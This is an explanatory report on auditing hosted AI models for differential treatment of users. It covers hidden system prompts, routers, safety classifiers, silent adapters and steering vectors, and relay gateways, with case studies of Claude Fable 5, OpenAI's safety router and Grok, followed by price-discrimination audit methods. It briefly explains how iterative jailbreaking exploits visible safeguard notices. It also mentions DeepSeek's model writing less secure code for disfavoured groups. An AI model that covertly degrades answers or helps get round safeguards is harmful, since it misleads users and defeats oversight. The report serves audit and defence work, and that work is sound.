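# Detecting whether a hosted AI model gives different users deliberately different answers

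## What it means for a hosted model to treat users differently

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers and answers requests sent over the internet. Most people use large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, this way. Some use an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and others use software that sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). In both cases the user sees only the question and the answer, and the company controls what happens in between.

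Two people can put the same question to the same named model and get systematically different answers without either noticing. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, contrasts this with conventional media, which send the same content to a large audience. An AI assistant tailors its answer to one person, usually in a private conversation, so nobody else can compare answers.

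Users interact with a served system, which is everything that turns a request into an answer. It includes the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the trained model), hidden instructions, memory, filters, routing and sampling settings. Any of these can vary from one user to the next while the displayed model name stays the same.

### The path of a request

When a user asks a chat app whether to take out a payday loan, the request comes with a login that links it to whatever the company stores about the account. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the background text it had received with his message, as he reported in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). The text included details he had not typed into the chat: his country, device, local hour and subscription plan, the age of his account (237 weeks), the share of his past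 chats that had gone to each model, and a tally of messages with "good" and "bad" interaction quality. This was one account in May 2025, as the model reproduced it, and OpenAI has since changed the feature.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the app can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes once), stored files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. *Offscript* (2025) also lists themes or styles and personal details among the personalisation features that leading providers offer. The effects can surprise even an expert such as Willison, who asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, which he had mentioned in earlier chats. A panel under some ChatGPT answers lists the remembered items that contributed, but OpenAI warns that it may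 not show every factor. Even with memory off, ChatGPT still uses some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Much of this material reaches the model through the system prompt, a block of text that the provider places ahead of the user's message. A few lines there are enough to hide personalisation from the user. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), the system prompt contained a summary of the user's past conversations and instructions to tailor answers to it without saying directly that it was there. Providers disclose only some of their own prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. The page omits the versions used in other chats, and Anthropic's updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API.

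Safety classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers by risk, can then stop or divert the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, describes classifiers that react to topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a request triggered one, the apps sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at release, and notified the user. The API refused it by default and gave a reason. The same text could therefore get a weaker model's answer in the apps and no answer through the API.

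A router picks which model answers a request. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a real-time router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models better suited to them. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the switch happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). More broadly, routing also includes version aliases (names like "latest" that point to the newest version), service tiers, regions and fallbacks after a failure. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) reviewed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026 and found that most provided parts of a record, such as the service tier, but none gave the customer a portable record of the full route behind a single answer.

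A provider can also change the model itself for some users. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, and a server can load it for some requests and not others. A steering vector changes behaviour by shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it computes. In the original Fable 5 system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic named both techniques as ways to limit some answers without telling the user, but it replaced that design within days. More crudely, as *Forty Questions* (2026) notes, a provider may quantise the weights (store them at lower precision to save memory) or alter how much the model reasons before it answers, and either can change the answers while the model's name stays the same.

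Some requests pass through a gateway, or relay, which is a company that forwards them to other companies' models. By default, the gateway OpenRouter favours cheaper providers, takes recent outages into account and falls back on the remaining providers when one fails, according to the documentation that Schmalbach surveyed. A gateway can also alter the requests and answers it passes on, and the provider behind it may never learn who the user is.

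### Why one user asking twice gets two answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the probability is spread. A high temperature spreads it across many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the top few. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

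The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the server always takes the top-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open Qwen model for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

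The cause is rounding. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. On an ordinary server, other people's traffic can therefore change an answer without anyone intending it.

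Comparing one answer from each user is therefore nearly useless. Suppose a model recommends the payday loan in 70% of its answers, whoever asks. Two users who ask once each will get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Now suppose it recommends the loan to one group 70% of the time and to another 90% of the time. If one user from each group asks once, they will still get the same advice 66% of the time, hiding the difference.

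### Defining the difference

The comparison has to be between distributions, the full range of answers that each user could get and how likely each answer is. Differential treatment is a difference in the distribution of answers that depends on who is asking, with the question held fixed. For some question,

P(answer | question, user A) ≠ P(answer | question, user B)

Timoneda uses a similar formulation for political speech. He treats a system's behaviour as a policy that depends on the topic and on what the system has inferred about the user. In the limiting case, the policy depends only on the topic.

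Whether a provider treats users differently is a separate question from whether it serves the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of answers an API produces with the distribution of the advertised model. This comparison detects model substitution, in which the provider answers some or all requests with a model other than the one named. A provider that quietly gives every customer a cheaper model fails this test even though it treats everyone alike. An auditor whose own account gets the advertised model learns nothing about what other accounts get.

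There is good evidence that ordinary accounts receive a different spread of answers than the API gives with no user history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste set questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the same models through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The paper attributes the gap to personalisation, but an app also adds a system prompt and its own settings, and this comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of memory.

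Whether the answers differ, which component makes them differ and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, and audits often conflate them. Suppose accounts from a poor district are told more often that a payday loan is a good idea. An outsider can establish this statistically. The component responsible might be a memory summary, a regional system prompt or a smaller model that takes over at busy hours, and Timoneda notes that in most cases developers disclose too little for an outsider to tell which step produced a behaviour. Intent is even harder to establish, because each of those components could have its effect by accident or by design. Targeting is differential treatment that someone intended. The term is neutral, since a provider may target users openly and for their own protection.

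### Cues in the prompt and data in the account

A difference in answers may depend on what the user's own text reveals or on account data the user never typed. An outside tester can tell these two cases apart, which narrows the search considerably.

Differences triggered by the prompt can come entirely from a model's weights. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, running on local machines with no account or provider involved. The models refused more often when the prompt introduced the user as a Black man, while an instruction worded in African American or Singaporean English nearly eliminated refusals. Each dialect condition used a single rewritten instruction, so the dialect results show how the models react to those phrases more than what real speakers experience.

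A model can treat users differently without anyone intending it. Training on human ratings teaches models to agree with users' stated beliefs, because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk. When asked about abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Timoneda allows that such patterns could come from rules that developers impose or habits that emerge in training, but the conversations alone are not enough to tell these apart.

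A model's weights respond only to the input the server gives them, which doesn't include a login or billing address unless the server adds it. Account data can therefore affect answers only if the serving system passes it to the model, as ChatGPT did with Willison's country and plan, or uses it to choose a different model, filter or adapter. If two accounts send identical text and their answers differ reliably, the cause is something outside the user's message that someone built, though they may not have foreseen the effect.

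ChatGPT, for example, treats users differently based on their predicted age. OpenAI announced age prediction for consumer plans in January 2026, in *Our approach to age prediction*. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics of a user's chats, the times of day when the account is active and how long it has existed. It can apply teen protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, even if the account's owner gave an adult's date of birth. Two adults can therefore send the same request and get different answers because one of them uses ChatGPT at hours typical of a teenager. Adults can reverse the classification by verifying their age.

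### Who might target users, and what else explains a difference

The provider has the most control and several motives. Cai and colleagues describe the financial one: a smaller or quantised model costs less to run, and a provider can also divert requests when the advertised model is overloaded. If it serves the advertised model with probability p and a substitute otherwise, the user's answers follow a mixture:

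P_mixed = p · P_advertised + (1 − p) · P_substitute

If a provider substitutes another model on one request in ten, the distribution of answers shifts by only a tenth of the gap between the two models. This becomes differential treatment when the substitution rate depends on the user, for instance when free accounts or unsophisticated customers get the substitute more often. A provider might also want to favour a business partner's products or a political cause. Timoneda observes that whoever controls a system's alignment controls a form of political speech that can change without notice and faces no external check.

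Other actors would need only part of that control. An employee who can edit system prompts or routing rules could change answers for money or out of conviction, without the company's knowledge. An intruder with the same access might target a single victim, such as a journalist or a firm whose programmers rely on the model for code. A gateway can serve a cheaper model than the one requested and keep the price difference. A government could order a provider to filter answers for residents of one country, or for one named person, and forbid the provider to disclose it. The examples of insiders, intruders and governments are inferred from what their access would allow, so they don't show how often these actors use it.

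An auditor has to weigh all this against legitimate, or at least innocent, reasons for treating users differently. Local law may require different content in different countries. Age protection is meant to change answers. Paying customers get more features. For example, ChatGPT's memory of past chats went to paid accounts in April 2025 and to free ones only that June, as Willison recorded. Companies also try out new features on live traffic, and Turley's statement described the safety router itself as a test, so two identical accounts may differ because one is in a trial. Many users have asked for personalisation and would complain without it.

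Differences between languages are harder to classify. Anthropic states that Claude's output quality varies by language, which is a technical limit. But Urman and Makhortykh, cited by Timoneda, found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A gap that large is hard to explain by fluency. It could come from a deliberate rule, an overcautious filter or the training data, and the refusal rates are not enough to tell which.

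### Matching tests to entry points

No single test covers every point where different treatment can enter. The basic tool is a pair of matched accounts that differ only in the characteristic under test. A duplicate control, a second account identical to the first, shows how much answers vary when the accounts do not differ, and a two-sample test estimates whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Testing some points requires a reference model, a trusted copy of the claimed model, which outsiders cannot run if the provider keeps the weights secret. Testing others may require attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware that identifies the software it runs.

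| Where the user's identity can enter | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Cues in the user's own text | Vary the stated identity or dialect within one account; repeat on a reference model to see whether the weights alone produce the effect |
| Account data and region | Send identical text from matched accounts that differ in one field, with a duplicate control |
| Memory and custom instructions | Give matched accounts different histories; repeat in chats with personalisation off |
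| Hidden system prompt | Compare accounts, and compare the app with the API; ask the model to print its background text, and treat the result as a lead |
| Safety classifiers | Compare rates of refusal and fallback notices across matched accounts, on sensitive and harmless questions |
| Router or model substitution | Run model-identification tests from each account, repeatedly and at different hours |
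| Adapters and steering vectors | Apply a two-sample test to matched accounts, or to one account and a reference model; use attestation or internal records to find the cause |
| Gateway | Send the same requests through the gateway and directly to the provider, then apply a two-sample test |

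## Known cases of undisclosed changes to what some users receive

AI companies have switched models, weakened answers and altered hidden instructions without telling users at the time. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies' own documents or from technical data that their software exposed to curious users. The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic described the practice in writing.

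### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company limited to vetted partners, but has more safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three kinds of request that would trigger a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). Anthropic warned that the classifiers that detect these requests were tuned cautiously and would catch some harmless ones. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

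Because the fallback is visible, people can count how often it happens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. Fable averaged 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Someone who saw only those two scores would have had little reason to suspect that a different model had finished a fifth of the trials.

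The system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities, described a fourth category that the launch post left out. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier (the most capable) language models. The examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), setting up training across many machines, and designing machine learning chips. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and nothing would alert the user. The methods included changing the prompt, applying steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the kind of training that produces adapters. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage in full.

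Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also stop customers willing to break them.

An outsider would have been unlikely to come across these limits by chance. At a rate of 0.03%, an auditor drawing requests at random from Fable's traffic would need a sample of n requests, where

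1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n ≥ 0.95

for a 95% chance of including even one weakened answer. That comes to about 10,000 requests, and the weakened answer would still look like an ordinary mediocre one. An auditor who knew which topics to try could have gone straight to them, but it was the system card that named the topics.

Comparing matched accounts might also have missed the limits, because the card described a trigger in the request and mentioned none in the account. Two customers asking for the same help with chip design could both have received the weaker answer and seen no difference. The concentration in a few organisations could simply reflect who does this kind of work. The weaker answer is differential treatment only if someone else can ask the same question and get the full answer. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was doing this by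 letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Goldman (2026) includes his post among the reactions collected in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. According to Goldman, the backlash began within hours of the release and included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company quickly agreed to change the policy, and a spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic said that from that week it would handle flagged requests as visibly as those in the other three categories. On 11 June it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and noted this in the changelog.

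The original card disclosed the practice and specified that Fable would not switch models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly reports that researchers noticed Fable quietly sending requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't mention it. Goldman also traces the backlash to the passage in the card. The practice became known because Anthropic disclosed it, and the company withdrew it within about two days, so outsiders had little time to detect it themselves. Outside testing can uncover this kind of behaviour, as it did when testers found DeepSeek's model writing less secure code for groups that the Chinese government disfavours. But if Anthropic had left three paragraphs out of a very long document, its customers might only ever have had a vague sense that Fable was poor at certain jobs.

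### Should a safeguard be silent?

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it kept the safeguard invisible so that it could release the model sooner. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. It said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed an earlier release with very few harmless requests caught by mistake.

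*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains how a visible notice can help people get round a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Jailbreakers often use a program that sends a prompt, checks whether the safeguard reacted, changes the wording and tries again, keeping the versions that got further. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method of this kind, called boundary-point jailbreaking, that works against Anthropic's classifiers. A visible notice clearly shows after each attempt whether the safeguard reacted. If the model returns slightly worse code instead, the program has to assess the quality of each answer, which is slower and much less reliable. An auditor looking for hidden limits would face the same difficulty.

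The essay also questions the defence that silence makes a safeguard harder to get round, because Anthropic used visible fallbacks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do more harm. Anthropic's statement suggests that it used a silent safeguard in this case because of the release schedule, as a robust visible classifier would have taken longer to build. The trade-off was real, since the company warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version.

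In the comments, one reader argued that a well-funded foreign laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers even without being told about them, so only ordinary users would be deceived. Another replied that a laboratory would have nothing to compare them with if it had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research. The second argument is stronger, at least for a laboratory with no other access to the model, and most customers also have nothing to compare the answers with.

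The main objection to hiding a safeguard is that users can't report mistakes they can't see. According to the essay, Anthropic's earlier classifiers improved partly because users complained about harmless requests being flagged. The company could also widen a hidden safeguard's scope over time, and users would notice at most that the model seemed to be getting worse.

It also damages trust among people whose requests may never trigger it. Much AI safety research, such as studying a model's internal workings or training it to behave well, looks much like frontier development. Almost none of the friends in the field whom the essay's author asked could tell whether their work would set off the safeguard. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his professional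 field.

Some invented numbers show why the damage falls so unevenly. Suppose Fable normally fails at 10% of hard tasks and a weakened Fable fails at 50%. For a customer with 0.03% of requests affected, only about one in 830 failures would happen only because of the safeguard. For a researcher with 30% of requests affected, about 55% would. The researcher doesn't know which of these cases is closer to their own, so they can't tell whether a bad answer means that the idea was bad, the model was weak or Anthropic had intervened.

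After the change, a commenter on the essay reported that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter would not have known without the notice. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that even attentive users can miss a switch to a weaker model.

### OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive and risky requests

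OpenAI announced its safety router in general terms before anyone detected it in use. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) said that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends more time working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI would do this whichever model the user had chosen, and the post did not promise a notice in the chat.

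On 27 September a user posted evidence on X that gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had never documented, was answering some messages. The name appeared in the metadata, the technical data that ChatGPT sends with each answer. The next day Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the router covered "sensitive and emotional topics". In a statement quoted by Willison, he added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the original announcement had mentioned only acute distress, and that users would see the switch clearly only if they asked. Many paying subscribers were furious at losing the model they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

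*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), by a pseudonymous author, examines 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. When the user asked it to "distil that last reply", GPT-5, the model the user had chosen, answered. When the user added praise and a pet name to much the same request, the metadata listed the safety model instead. This is good evidence that the router could react to harmless affection. Lex also claims that any emotional or personal wording triggers it, but 48 exchanges are too few to establish that, especially since the earlier conversation may also have influenced the router.

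A similar episode followed in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card that it was "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" to protect against cyberattacks. The same sentence mentioned inviting affected users to apply for trusted access, a scheme for people who do legitimate security work. A user can't tell from a general disclosure like this whether it applies to them.

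On 12 February a subscriber on the Pro plan posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News. The subscriber had been using the model since the morning, and in the afternoon it suddenly became slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that OpenAI's server had named the older GPT-5.2 as the model that produced the answer. According to a later comment in the thread, the rerouting came back even after the user had passed OpenAI's cybersecurity verification. The thread does not establish why the switch happened or how many others it affected.

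Both discoveries depended on the model name reported by OpenAI's own software. Checking that name takes almost no effort and will reveal a switch that the company doesn't mention in the chat, unless the company puts a false name in the metadata. The check also can't detect a change like Fable's, where the model's name would have stayed the same.

By April 2026 users had a routine for checking whether they had been rerouted to another model. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) advised users the system had wrongly flagged to send a trivial test command and read the model's name in the output. They could then report the mistake or apply for trusted access. This test is useful only if rerouting can carry over to harmless requests, which suggests that it could apply to an account for a time.

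OpenAI has since disclosed that it treats some accounts differently. It explains on its GPT-5.6 help page that an account with many recent risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology may temporarily face extra checks on every request, whatever the subject. Once the checks reach ChatGPT, a person's activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can also affect their ChatGPT requests. Two people can therefore send the same harmless question and one will wait longer for the answer. But that user sees a message and can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI says it will not silently switch models through this control, but that promise covers only this feature. For some of its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an API customer's access. Requests then return the error code cyber_policy, which the customer's software can recognise.

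### The altered prompt in Grok

In May 2025, a hidden change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, affected all users at once. Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI released its statement on 16 May, so users received strange answers for about two days without an official explanation.

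It was the second such incident that year. Grok had briefly censored certain sources in February, and xAI had blamed that on an unauthorised change too.

The change to Grok's system prompt applied across the whole service, so it was not a case of targeting, but it shows that one insider can alter a model's answers without retraining it. The change was easy to notice because Grok repeated itself in public, where anyone could compare its answers. An insider who wanted to mislead one person could add a condition to the prompt so that the instruction applied only to that person's account. This would be harder to detect if the answers were plausible and appeared in a private chat, where other users couldn't see them.

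xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks on employees' changes, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures would make a repeat of the May incident harder. They would do less against a change aimed at a few accounts. Readers can inspect a published prompt, but they cannot confirm that the server uses the same text for every user, and an employee who can get round the review might also be able to serve an unpublished version. A monitoring team is more likely to notice a chatbot that keeps raising one odd subject than one that occasionally gives a particular customer bad financial advice.

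### Attackers between the user and the provider

Someone outside the provider can also alter answers if they control a point that the traffic passes through. Ordinary web encryption stops strangers on the network from reading or changing a message, but only between the two ends of an encrypted connection. A gateway ends the user's connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds the request and the answer as plain text. The filtering system on an office network may do the same. A malicious browser extension or a tampered app can read and change the text on the user's device.

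An attacker in any of these places can see who is asking and what about, and interfere with only a few chosen users. They might add a hidden instruction to the request, send it to a different model, or edit the answer on its way back, for instance by changing one line of code or the account number for a payment. Auditors have measured gateways substituting other models for the ones customers requested, but an operator who does this to save money doesn't need to single anyone out.

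The provider may not know that anything is wrong. If the attacker edits the answer, the provider's logs contain a normal request and the model's real answer. If the attacker edits the request, the logs contain a sensible answer to a question the user never asked. Published system prompts and safeguards on the provider's servers don't help, because the change happens elsewhere.

Users can check for an attacker on the route by comparing answers from the suspected route with answers from one that avoids it, which they can't do when they suspect the provider itself. This works if the attacker interferes often enough to show up in a sample. For a single suspicious answer, the user can ask the provider for its record of the exchange and compare it with the text on their screen. Both should be copies of the same request and answer, so random variation between answers doesn't matter, and any unexplained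 difference in wording means something changed along the way.

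## What audits of personalised prices teach about method

Online shoppers can't easily find out what prices a shop showed other people, just as chatbot users can't easily find out what answers others received. In 2000 Amazon briefly tried an algorithm that personalised prices for frequent shoppers, and the travel site Orbitz later ranked expensive hotels higher for people using Apple computers. To detect such practices, researchers had to learn how to fairly compare the offers shown to different people, and much of their method also works for AI answers.

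### Separating personalisation from noise

Two customers may see different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Stock sells out, shops change their prices during the day, and a large site's data centres can briefly be out of sync. Mikians and colleagues gave shoppers a browser extension for reporting suspicious products in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013). Over three months they found prices that varied consistently between locations, but they had no duplicate controls. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), by Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, added these controls by adapting a method from research on web search.

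The researchers counted a difference as personalisation only if it came from something the customer's device sent to the shop, such as a cookie (a small file that identifies a returning browser), the browser type or the internet address. Motive was not part of the definition. They looked for price discrimination (different prices for the same product) and price steering (showing people different products, or the same products in a different order).

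To test whether a shop charges users of the Safari browser more than users of Firefox, an auditor sends the same search at the same moment from one Safari browser and two identical Firefox browsers. If D is the share of products whose prices differ between two sets of results, then

effect of the browser ≈ D(Firefox, Safari) − D(Firefox, duplicate Firefox)

The second term is the noise. The method gives a rate over many searches and can't show whether any single difference was personalisation.

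The team recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $1 each. One hundred searched general shops, another hundred searched for hotels and the rest searched for rental cars, across 16 sites with 20 searches per site. Their traffic passed through the researchers' server, which repeated each search twice without cookies, at the same time and from the same address in Boston. Differences between the results of the two searches without cookies measured the noise, and any larger difference between the participant's results and those of a search without cookies counted as personalisation.

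On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products differed in price. But four general retailers and five travel sites treated participants differently by more than noise could explain. Where prices differed, participants on average saw higher prices than the blank searches returned, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One participant saw a hotel at $633, while both blank searches returned $565.

The team couldn't tell why from these results, because each participant had a different browser, history and set of cookies, so it built synthetic accounts. To test a feature with n possible values, the team ran n + 1 automated browsers, one for each value and one duplicate. It gave some accounts a purchase history by reserving hotel rooms that guests pay for on arrival, then cancelling the bookings. One account on each site booked the cheapest room every night for a week, at an average of $108, and another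 booked the most expensive, at $329.

For steering, they scored each page of results by

DCG = g(r_1) + Σ_{i=2..k} g(r_i) / log₂(i)

where g(r_i) is the price of the product in position i. Dividing this by the score of the most expensive possible ordering gives a number that rises as costly products move up the page. Most of the tests found nothing, but the synthetic accounts revealed a trigger on seven sites.

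| Site | What made the difference | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Being logged in | About 5% of hotels had a different price, on average $12 lower |
| Travelocity | Using Safari on an iPhone or iPad | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | More expensive products near the top; on Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by 41 cents on average |
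| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap rooms | A different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | A random test group | Different hotels, with more expensive ones near the top for some groups |

The Cheaptickets result is the most useful for method because the site openly labelled those prices "Members Only", so the researchers could confirm that their system detected a difference they already knew existed. An AI auditor can run the same kind of check on a difference the provider has announced, such as ChatGPT's teen protections.

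The design nearly failed on Expedia. The control account never matched the account identical to it, yet it matched other accounts day after day. The researchers suspected that Expedia was running an A/B test, in which a site randomly assigns visitors to groups and shows each group a different version. One of their browsers deleted its cookies after every request, so they checked which group its results matched. It moved between groups, matching the first 62% of the time, the second 21% and the third 9%. Expedia's managers confirmed that the company tested extensively on users.

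Random groups like these can fool an auditor who uses only three accounts. Suppose a site assigns accounts to groups with Expedia's probabilities and pays no attention to the browser. The chance that both Firefox accounts land in one group and the Safari account in another is

Σ p_i²(1 − p_i) = 0.62² × 0.38 + 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.09² × 0.91 ≈ 0.19

In about one audit in five, the duplicates would agree, the Safari account would differ, and the auditor would wrongly blame the browser. More searches from the same accounts would not help much, because each account stays in its test group until the site reshuffles the groups. The remedy is to run several accounts for each value of the feature. AI companies also test features on live traffic, so an audit of a chatbot needs the same protection.

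### The same groceries at five prices

Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, bought Eversight in 2022 and used its software to run price experiments. Its marketing to retailers included the line "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, describes its test of the platform with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union.

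Five tests in September 2025 covered Safeway and Target stores in Seattle, Washington, Saint Paul and North Canton, Ohio. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots without buying anything. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, many had missing items or had picked the wrong store or size of box, so the analysis used 193 submissions.

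About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. Groundwork Collaborative converted this to roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four, but a family would pay that much extra only if it always got the high prices.

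The tests had no planned duplicate control, but the pattern of prices provided much the same evidence. At the Saint Paul Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter had a total of $81.24, and 5% had $86.78. A delay between data centres would be unlikely to produce groups of strangers whose prices matched to the cent. In the fifth test, the volunteers sat in one room about a mile from a Safeway, and their results looked the same as those from the video calls, so the shoppers' location probably wasn't the cause.

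The study gives strong evidence that Instacart showed people different prices, but it doesn't show that Instacart used personal data to set them. A company that assigns customers to price groups at random would produce the same screenshots as one that sorts them by income. Telling them apart requires testing whether shoppers' characteristics predict their prices. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, then used regression to consider these factors together. They found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful.

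That result is consistent with random assignment but doesn't rule out the use of personal data. The volunteers were few and not representative, the team had no shopping history for those in the Safeway tests, and a pricing system could use data that no survey collected. Instacart's software could target offers at new customers or at people near a competing shop, and the company had advertised that it could use household income and purchase history in experiments. These capabilities are weaker evidence of personalised pricing than a record of how Instacart actually set the prices.

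Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It added that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, and that most customers see the standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, Instacart was giving a few people a discount. Groundwork Collaborative described the same kind of pattern as most shoppers paying more, and we can't tell from screenshots which description is right.

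They also couldn't show who had set the price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged copying Target's public prices and adding a charge whose size it was still testing. An auditor who relied on the shop's name would have blamed the wrong company, and the same could happen when a gateway sits between a user and an AI provider. Instacart ended its price tests on 22 December 2025.

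### Running a fair comparison

Simultaneous requests matter because a shop can change its prices at any moment. Hannak and colleagues sent each search from all their accounts at once so that a price change would affect every account equally and all the accounts would have the same search history at each step. AI companies update models and redirect traffic during the day, so prompts sent from two accounts an hour apart may reach different versions of the service.

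An auditor should also either hold location fixed or make it the only thing that varies. Hannak and colleagues used neighbouring internet addresses in Boston and sent all their requests for a site to the same servers. This kept differences between places out of the results, but it also meant they could not detect prices that depended on where a customer lived. Such prices exist. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed only a browser's location and found that customers in San Francisco paid more for the same New York hotel rooms than customers in Phoenix. With a chatbot, the auditor can usually fix the address that a request comes from but can't choose which data centre answers it.

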